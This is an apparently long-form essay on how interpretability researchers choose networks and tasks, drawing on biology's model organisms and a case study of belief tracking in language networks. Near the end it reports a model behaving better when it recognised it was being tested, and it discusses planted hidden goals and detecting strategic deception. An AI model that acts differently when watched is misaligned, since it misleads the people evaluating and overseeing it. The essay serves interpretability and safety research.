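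The broadest claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh and colleagues, 2024), which holds that as networks become more capable, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from pictures. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues retested the evidence. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), they found that similarity scores can be higher by chance when networks are larger or when comparisons combine many layers. After they corrected for this, larger networks were still more alike in which inputs they represent as close neighbours, but the trend towards the same overall arrangement mostly disappeared.

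Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove the trend because of how it treats the best match among many layers. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges. Even if networks agreed on which inputs are similar, they might not share circuits. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports that networks agreed most in how they process the input, but that this agreement did not extend to the computations that turn the input into an answer.

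Together, the measurements support a modest use of one network as a stand-in for another. A circuit found in one network is a reasonable basis for guessing what kind of mechanism another might use, but a poor guide to which heads or neurons carry it out.

### Targets that keep changing

Laboratory flies today belong to the same species as Morgan's. When Konopka and Benzer mapped their clock mutants in 1971, they could build on maps that Sturtevant had begun almost sixty years earlier. Medical researchers who study mice also have a stable target, because the human body has hardly changed in that time.

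GPT-2 small has not changed since 2019, and a saved file is more stable than any laboratory strain. But developers replace their leading networks within months, so a researcher who spends a year studying one in detail may finish after its developer has withdrawn it. This turnover makes it riskier to concentrate research on a single standard network, unless the findings also hold for its successors.

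Findings about one network may not hold in newer ones, because new networks often differ in size, design and training at once. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads matter less to learning from examples in larger networks. Olah noticed that in some of the largest image-recognition networks, a kind of feature that detects a boundary between fine and coarse texture seems to split into several more specialised features. He also speculated that when an ability such as arithmetic appears suddenly at a certain size, a new internal strategy may have displaced an old one.

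A network's design can also matter. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its weights for each token. It depended most on previous-token heads on three of Xu's four tasks. Xu suggests that other mixture-of-experts networks will do the same, but one example is very weak evidence.

One advantage of turnover is that each new network lets researchers test old claims. They have found induction heads in many networks, which supports at least the claim that these heads exist. They can keep testing a finding this way if they record it as a procedure that others can run on the next network, rather than as a list of heads in the last one.

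### Networks made to order

Biologists alter their animals too, as Bridges did when he rebuilt the fly's chromosomes, but they have to start with something that evolved. AI researchers choose the data, design, objective and seed. They can change one of these, train again and see whether a circuit still forms, as Bali and colleagues did with the penalty on large weights. Being able to retrain is the best reason to use small networks in place of large ones when studying why networks develop as they do, since nobody can afford to retrain a leading commercial network fifty times.

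A network's makers can also easily build in what they expect to find. Sparse networks and planted-behaviour networks both carry this risk.

*Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes networks tailored to a different target, the human brain. Toneva's group further trains a language network on recordings of brain activity from people who are, for example, listening to an audiobook. The tuned network can predict brain activity in new people and for new stories.

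Good prediction need not mean a shared mechanism, as Toneva's own work shows. Networks trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which seemed odd because that region processes sound. The networks represented word length, and longer written words usually have more sounds. When her group removed this information from a network, it could no longer predict the activity. Full access to the network made this test possible, but the group thought of it because neuroscientists already understood the auditory cortex fairly well.

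### Whether neuroscience's lessons still apply

Hu and colleagues argue that neuroscientists and interpretability researchers face the same problem of inference, even though their access to the systems they study differs. Neuroscientists first explained perception through neurons that respond to a particular thing, such as a face. They later found that much of the information is spread across many neurons, and that what a neuron responds to does not show what it contributes. Research on image-recognition networks went through much the same stages. Hu and colleagues advise asking separately whether a network contains some information, whether the network uses that information, which component does what, and whether the answer holds in other networks.

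The parallel with neuroscience shows that the problems recur, but it's weaker evidence that neuroscience can prevent them. Hu and colleagues say that researchers who studied image-recognition networks repeated the history despite the precedents. Olah is grateful for advice from neuroscientists, but he thinks his field should exploit its advantages over neuroscience "as ruthlessly as possible", because after decades of work, brilliant neuroscientists have only begun to understand the brain.

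Both positions are reasonable because they concern different lessons. Warnings about inference apply to networks, though warnings about noisy recordings and missed neurons mostly do not. Even in neuroscience, better recording has not made the warnings about inference obsolete. Ba (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability*, notes that researchers have become much better at recording the brain over the past decade but still have no theory of how its computations produce intelligent behaviour.

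Others doubt that either field should begin with small parts. Bali and colleagues cite Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott, who argued in 2025 that current AI systems are too complex to explain neuron by neuron or circuit by circuit, and that researchers should instead study patterns of activity across many neurons. If they are right, a small stand-in with a neat circuit could be a particularly bad choice. The finding that the residual stream varies less between copies than individual heads do gives their view some support. But the circuits for addition and induction led to successful predictions about larger networks, so starting with small parts has sometimes worked.

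A few neuroscientists would reverse the relationship and use networks as stand-ins for animals. In *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, Whittington and Dorrell (2026) argue that few biological details restrict which algorithms a brain can learn. Two of the most important, in their view, are that neurons cannot fire at a negative rate and that activity uses energy. Artificial networks with these restrictions often develop neurons that respond like those in the brain, so experiments on networks might replace some expensive experiments on animals. They admit that their thesis is far from proven. Their best cases come from brain regions involved in memory and planning. In vision, neuroscientists do not know the brain's algorithm and often do not know what task it is solving, so they would struggle to tell whether a network worked the same way.

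## Choosing a network and a behaviour

Interpretability researchers have to choose a network and a behaviour to study before they know how far their findings will generalise. Earlier choices in biology and AI give some idea of what to check.

| System | Why researchers chose it | What carried over | What did not | What exposed the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squid giant axon | wide enough for electrodes | sodium and potassium conductances that depend on voltage | the energy cost of a spike; the jump to rapid firing | recordings from rat axons and sea slug neurons |
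| Fruit fly | cheap, fast-breeding and already in the laboratory | Hox genes; the clock gene *period* | *bicoid* | a search for the gene in other insects |
| *C. elegans* | few neurons; small enough for an electron microscope | microRNAs | the fixed pattern of cell division | studies of mammal embryos |
| V1 of anaesthetised cats | the eyes stay still | neurons that prefer lines at one angle | the standard equations, for many neurons | recordings that did not select responsive neurons |
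| Chess | exact rules, ratings and tournaments | little, beyond the psychology of expert memory | searching every move | the game of Go |
| One-layer network for modular addition | small enough to work out completely | numbers placed on circles | the frequencies, and perhaps the way angles are combined | interventions on language networks |
| Two-layer network without MLPs | one head's effect on another is easy to trace | the existence of induction heads | their importance for learning from examples | disabling them while sparing function-vector heads |
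| GPT-2 small | free, and runs on an ordinary computer | the kinds of component in the indirect-object circuit | which heads do the work | copies of Pythia saved during training |
| Planted-behaviour networks | researchers know the quirk | not yet known | a tool's success with one way of planting the quirk | planting the same quirk in seven ways |

In every row, researchers found the limit by changing something the original work had held fixed, such as the species, the way of picking neurons or the size of the network. More of the same work on the original system would rarely have revealed it. The table contains only well-known cases, so it can't show how often such choices succeed.

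### Six steps

The cases suggest six steps for choosing a network and a behaviour. Nobody has tested the steps as a whole, and there is a case against each of them. Dietrich and colleagues found that biologists reweigh their criteria for each project, so the steps work better as questions than as a scoring system.

1. State the question and the target. Brenner listed the properties he needed before he looked for an animal, whereas Morgan came to gene maps while using flies for something else. Richard Burian, whom Dietrich and colleagues cite, observed that an organism's features can lead researchers to questions that suit it better. This is often a good thing, but a researcher whose question changes should say so.

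2. Decide whether the system is an exemplar or a surrogate. The squid axon was a good exemplar of how a spike arises, but it misled people when they used it as a surrogate for rat axons in an energy budget. It is possible to decide too early, though. *Lin-4* looked like a peculiarity of worms until related genes turned up in other animals.

3. Pick the behaviour in which the mechanism is most exposed. The search for place cells in birds succeeded in a species that hides food. The danger is that exposed mechanisms are not a fair sample of the rest, as with GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit.

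4. Ask whether the property that makes the system convenient also makes it atypical. Leaving out the MLPs, for example, may have exaggerated the importance of induction heads. But a system that looks very unlike the target can still be a good choice. Arcadia Science's *A data-driven approach to match organisms and research problems*, published in 2024, compares species with people by the physical and chemical properties of their proteins as well as by sequence. For one form of male infertility, the method picked out a single-celled green alga, which swims with a tail built much like a sperm's. Algae with mutations in the relevant genes swam badly, and compounds that help sperm move helped them too. The method also suggests single-celled organisms for studying spinal muscular atrophy, a disease of nerves and muscles, but Arcadia Science had not tested that suggestion in the laboratory when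 a reader asked in 2025.

5. Fix in advance a comparison set that varies seed, family and size. Choosing it beforehand makes it harder to leave out the networks that disagree. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for heads that attend to the previous token in nine seeds of each of four small Pythia networks. The heads appeared after roughly 1,000 training steps in all four sizes, somewhat earlier in the larger ones, but their positions varied much more. Nobody could have learned from one network that the timing was general and the position was not. On the other side, Hodgkin and Huxley worked almost entirely on one kind of axon and left most of the comparing to others. A researcher who has to analyse ten networks may never work out the mechanism in any of them.

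6. State the scope claimed and what result would narrow it. Hodgkin and Huxley did the first when they limited their equations to the squid axon. Trott lists five ways in which two networks might share a mechanism: what its components do, where they are, when in training they form, how they interact with other components, and which region of the weights or activations they occupy. A claim may hold in some of these ways and fail in others. Caution has a cost too. Olsson and colleagues claimed too much for induction heads, but other researchers learned more from testing that claim than they would have from a modest one about two-layer networks.

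### A task for studying belief

Suppose a researcher wants to know how a language network tracks what each character in a story believes. Psychologists use false-belief stories to study this ability in people. In one such story, John puts a book in a box and leaves the room, and then someone moves the book to a basket. A person who understands that John didn't see the move will expect him to look in the box.

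The question is which internal steps allow a network to answer according to what a character knows, even when the facts are different. A sensible target is the class of instruction-following transformers that can do this reliably, so the chosen network is an exemplar. If a company used the same network to predict whether its own closed assistant tracks what a user has been told, the network would be a surrogate, and the company would then have to repeat the interventions on the assistant.

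The next choice is which version of the task to use. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 192 box-and-basket passages to 41 open networks and measured which location each network considered more likely. Only 14 networks responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best network got 74.5 percent of the passages right and the average was 56.4 percent, compared with about 83 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. These passages are useful for comparing networks but less useful for finding a mechanism, because a network that is so often wrong may not have a consistent one.

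For *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) needed a task that networks could solve and that came in pairs of stories differing in one detail. They considered BigToM, an existing set of everyday stories, but changing a detail often made the rest of a story incoherent. In one story, someone opens a gate and releases a flood. If the gate stays shut, the later sentences about the flood make no sense.

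They therefore wrote their own stories, called CausalToM. In a typical story, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, and then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The text may also say whether Bob can see what Carla does. A researcher can independently change the names, the containers, the drinks and who sees whom. If Bob did not see Carla fill the cup, the right answer to "What does Bob believe the cup contains?" is "unknown".

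CausalToM exposes the mechanism well, but its stories lack the mistaken beliefs that make false-belief stories interesting. Each container is filled only once, so a character either knows what is in it or has no belief about it. The prompt also states the rules for how characters form beliefs, so the network doesn't have to infer them.

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) uses a version in which belief and reality conflict. A typical text is "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by a question about either Anna's belief or the fact. Two colours appear in random order, so a network can't succeed by copying the only colour or the latest one. A related task shows why such checks are necessary. A Qwen network with 3 billion weights got 87 percent right, but its accuracy differed by 28 percentage points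 depending on which of two painters had acted last.

A researcher could reasonably use CausalToM to find the mechanism and keep the conflict between belief and fact for a later test.

### A network that can do it

Many convenient networks are too weak for this task. Prakash and colleagues tested 15 networks on CausalToM, and the table gives the accuracy of eight. "Instruct" marks networks that their developers trained further to follow instructions.

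| Network | Weights | Visibility not mentioned | Visibility stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 7 billion | 94.8% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8 billion | 72.2% | 31.0% |
| Qwen2.5, without instruction training | 14 billion | 86.5% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 14 billion | 96.2% | 91.2% |
| Gemma 3 Instruct | 27 billion | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 32 billion | 81.4% | 67.9% |
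| Llama 3 Instruct | 70 billion | 95.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 405 billion | 88.3% | 97.0% |

Only the 14-billion-weight Qwen and the two largest Llamas scored above 80 percent in both conditions. The Qwen is the natural first choice because it is about as accurate as the 70-billion-weight Llama and a fifth of the size. Prakash and colleagues did most of their work on that Llama and used the other two networks to check the results. They could run the two smaller networks on the same two graphics processors, so size mattered less to them than it would to a group with less equipment.

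Pythia is attractive because its developers saved many copies of it during training. *Mechanist* (2026), which describes an AI system for discovering mechanisms, reports "belief heads" in Pythia networks with 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights. Disabling these heads did more damage as the corresponding abilities developed, and the system found similar heads in OLMo. But Steele and colleagues found that three networks from different families, each with about 3 billion weights, failed their test of what a character could see, while three with about 7 billion passed. The tasks differ, so the results need not conflict. Pythia might be a good choice for studying how the ability begins, but not for explaining how networks that have mastered it work.

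Networks chosen for their accuracy are also unusual. In the larger survey, Trott and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly with the number of weights, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase. The other two factors, the amount of training text and instruction training, did not add a significant effect. A finding from the three accurate networks therefore applies to networks that can do the task, not to language networks in general. Prakash and colleagues also ran their main experiments only on stories that the network answered correctly, so the results do not explain its mistakes.

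### How the network finds the answer

In stories where nobody sees anyone else, Prakash and colleagues concluded that the 70-billion-weight Llama works as follows:

1. The network labels each character, container and drink by whether it came first or second of its kind. Bob, the bottle and the beer are all labelled "first".
2. At the position of the word "beer", it stores the labels of Bob and the bottle alongside the label of the beer.
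3. When the question asks what Bob believes the bottle contains, the network copies the labels of Bob and the bottle to the last position. Attention heads match them with the stored pair and retrieve the label of the drink.
4. Later heads use that label to find the drink itself, and the network answers "beer".

The researchers call each of these retrievals a lookback. Their best evidence is an intervention with a surprising prediction. Suppose the original story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the answer to its question is "coffee". Another story has different drinks and the characters in the opposite order, and its answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers copied the activation at the last position from the tea story into the original. When they copied it from layers after 56, the network answered "tea", so by then the activation contained the word. When they copied it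 from layers 34 to 52, the network answered "beer", the first drink in the original story. This makes sense if the activation at those layers contains only the label "first".

If the text states that Bob can see Carla, another lookback brings information about Carla to the question about Bob. The researchers suspect that this information is Carla's label, but they could not determine this from two-character stories.

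The design of CausalToM could have encouraged this mechanism, because the labels record the order of mention and the stories introduce everything in strict order, one character at a time. Prakash and colleagues partly checked this with BigToM, whose stories are less regular and include false beliefs. The answer's label appeared at the last position in nearly the same layers, 33 to 51, but in different directions in the activations. They call this evidence preliminary because BigToM did not allow all the experiments. With three characters who could not see one another, the Qwen network used the same lookbacks. When the text also stated who could see whom, none of the three networks consistently solved the three-character stories, so there was no reliable behaviour to explain.

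### Checking the comparison set

The published study covers a good range of network sizes but a narrower range of families, since two of its three networks are Llamas, and it does not vary the seed. The 405-billion-weight Llama and the Qwen gave the same pattern when the researchers swapped whole activations. The finer tests, which swap only the relevant part of an activation, required too much computing to repeat on these two networks. Adding the 32-billion-weight OLMo and the 7-billion-weight Qwen could improve the set with little extra computing, at least for stories that do not mention visibility.

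Varying the seed is much harder. The largest Pythia model with copies from different seeds has 410 million weights, which is almost certainly too small for this task, and training several copies of a 14-billion-weight network would be very expensive. The researcher therefore can't follow the fifth step in full, and has to say that nobody knows whether another seed would produce the same mechanism.

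Steele and colleagues provide a partly independent check, using Qwen, Mistral and OLMo 2 networks with 7 and 14 billion weights. They looked for small parts of the activations that control the answer and found two kinds. The first holds the colour, and changing it affected answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so it does not distinguish the two. The second, at the end of the question, selects which colour the network reports. When they transplanted it from a text about a different object in a third colour, the network switched between Anna's colour and the true one every time and never gave the third.

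The limit for calling the selectors for belief and reality separate was set before Mistral and OLMo were tested. Using the wrong selector had to have less than 30 percent of the effect of using the right one. The figure was at most 1 percent in those two networks and up to 28 percent in the Qwen networks. This is a good example of setting a limit in advance, though the Qwen figure came close to it.

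Steele and colleagues regard the lookback as one of two ways to fill the part that holds the value. In their view, the network uses it when it has to work out a belief from what a character saw. If the text states the belief, the network doesn't need the lookback. CausalToM's questions are only about beliefs, so it was unlikely to reveal the selectors. Prakash and colleagues chose a good task for studying how a network retrieves a belief, but a poor one for studying how it keeps a false belief separate from the truth.

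Their evidence best supports the claim that several large, instruction-trained networks answer questions about short, orderly stories by looking up order labels and then words. In Trott's terms, the claim covers what the components do, how they interact and roughly which layers they occupy. It does not cover the exact directions in the activations, which already differ between CausalToM and BigToM, or when in training the mechanism forms. If a network from another family solved the task but never answered "beer" in the swap between the coffee and tea stories, the claim would have to exclude that family. It would also have to be narrower if the mechanism failed in stories that mention the characters in one order and their containers in another.

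### One network, many networks or the frontier

Researchers who agree on these steps may still disagree about whether to concentrate most of the field's effort on one shared network. The obvious precedents for doing so are Morgan's flies and Brenner's worms, where each new map, mutant or wiring diagram made the next experiment easier. The main objection is that a community can spend years on peculiarities of its standard system, as worm biologists did with the feeding habits of the N2 strain. The networks that are easiest to share are also too small to track beliefs reliably, so a standard network for studying belief tracking would have to be much larger than GPT-2 small.

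Others would compare many networks, much as Krogh compared salt uptake across the animal kingdom and researchers compared place cells in birds on a smaller scale. Trott and colleagues note that their earlier study of false beliefs used a single closed network, which its developer has since withdrawn, so nobody can repeat it. Their survey of 41 networks avoids that problem. It shows which networks respond to beliefs and can show which properties go with that ability, but it doesn't show how the networks do it. The 41 networks also come from five families, whose members share much of their training, so they vary less than 41 unrelated networks would. Arcadia Science faces a similar limit, since it chose the 65 species in its database partly because biologists can work with them in the laboratory.

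In late 2025, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind argued for a third strategy, which it calls pragmatic interpretability. Neel Nanda, who runs the team, was the first author of the modular addition study. The team had been disappointed by progress towards fully reverse-engineering networks, including its own, and had found that most existing methods work poorly on the behaviours that now matter, which involve large networks, complex environments and long written reasoning. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a "proxy task", a measurable test on current networks that tracks progress towards that goal. The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the network's written reasoning.

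*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* uses a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its main example. When Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behaviour, the rate of such behaviour unexpectedly fell to zero, because the network had become much better at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers subtracted from the network's activations a direction associated with recognising tests, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, emphasised that this simple method worked better than more complex ones.

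The team also cites its own work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 improving them, judging progress mostly by how accurately they reconstructed activations, but later concluded that it had learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected detectors built from the autoencoders' features to work better on unfamiliar data, and they mostly did not. The autoencoders were still useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

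This strategy considers toy networks, GPT-2 small and planted-behaviour networks risky places to start, because a researcher may study quirks that don't generalise. The team does not rule them out, though, and lists uncovering a planted network's hidden goal as a possible proxy task. The strategy's best biological precedent is probably the work on rat axons, where researchers measured sodium currents directly instead of relying on a figure from squid, and so corrected the brain's energy budget.

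In computer chess, winning tournaments was a proxy that replaced the original goal. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* acknowledges this danger and advises researchers to keep asking how a proxy could stop tracking the goal. For instance, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions in a network's reasoning could score perfectly on a test and still miss strategic deception. The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that the problem goes deeper. If interpretability methods have to beat methods that take less work and ignore a network's internals, the work that survives is whatever wins the comparison, whether or not it explains anything.

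Some readers of the original post also objected that nobody can predict the uses of basic discoveries. The team agrees that part of the field should follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already prefer to work this way. It suggests that researchers check after about two weeks whether an exploratory project looks promising, and continue only if they deliberately decide to. *Lin-4* is a hard case for this rule, because its wider importance took seven years to emerge and a demand for early usefulness might well have ended the work. But one such success doesn't show that curiosity-driven research usually leads to useful discoveries.

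Supporters of the strategies also disagree less about what counts as understanding than their argument suggests. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines it as the ability to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. The prediction that a network would answer "beer" meets that definition, although it has no immediate use. Prakash and colleagues hope that such work will help people detect deception, because deceiving someone depends on tracking what they believe. To persuade a pragmatist, they would need to show that a detector based on lookbacks catches deception that a careful reader of the network's output would miss.
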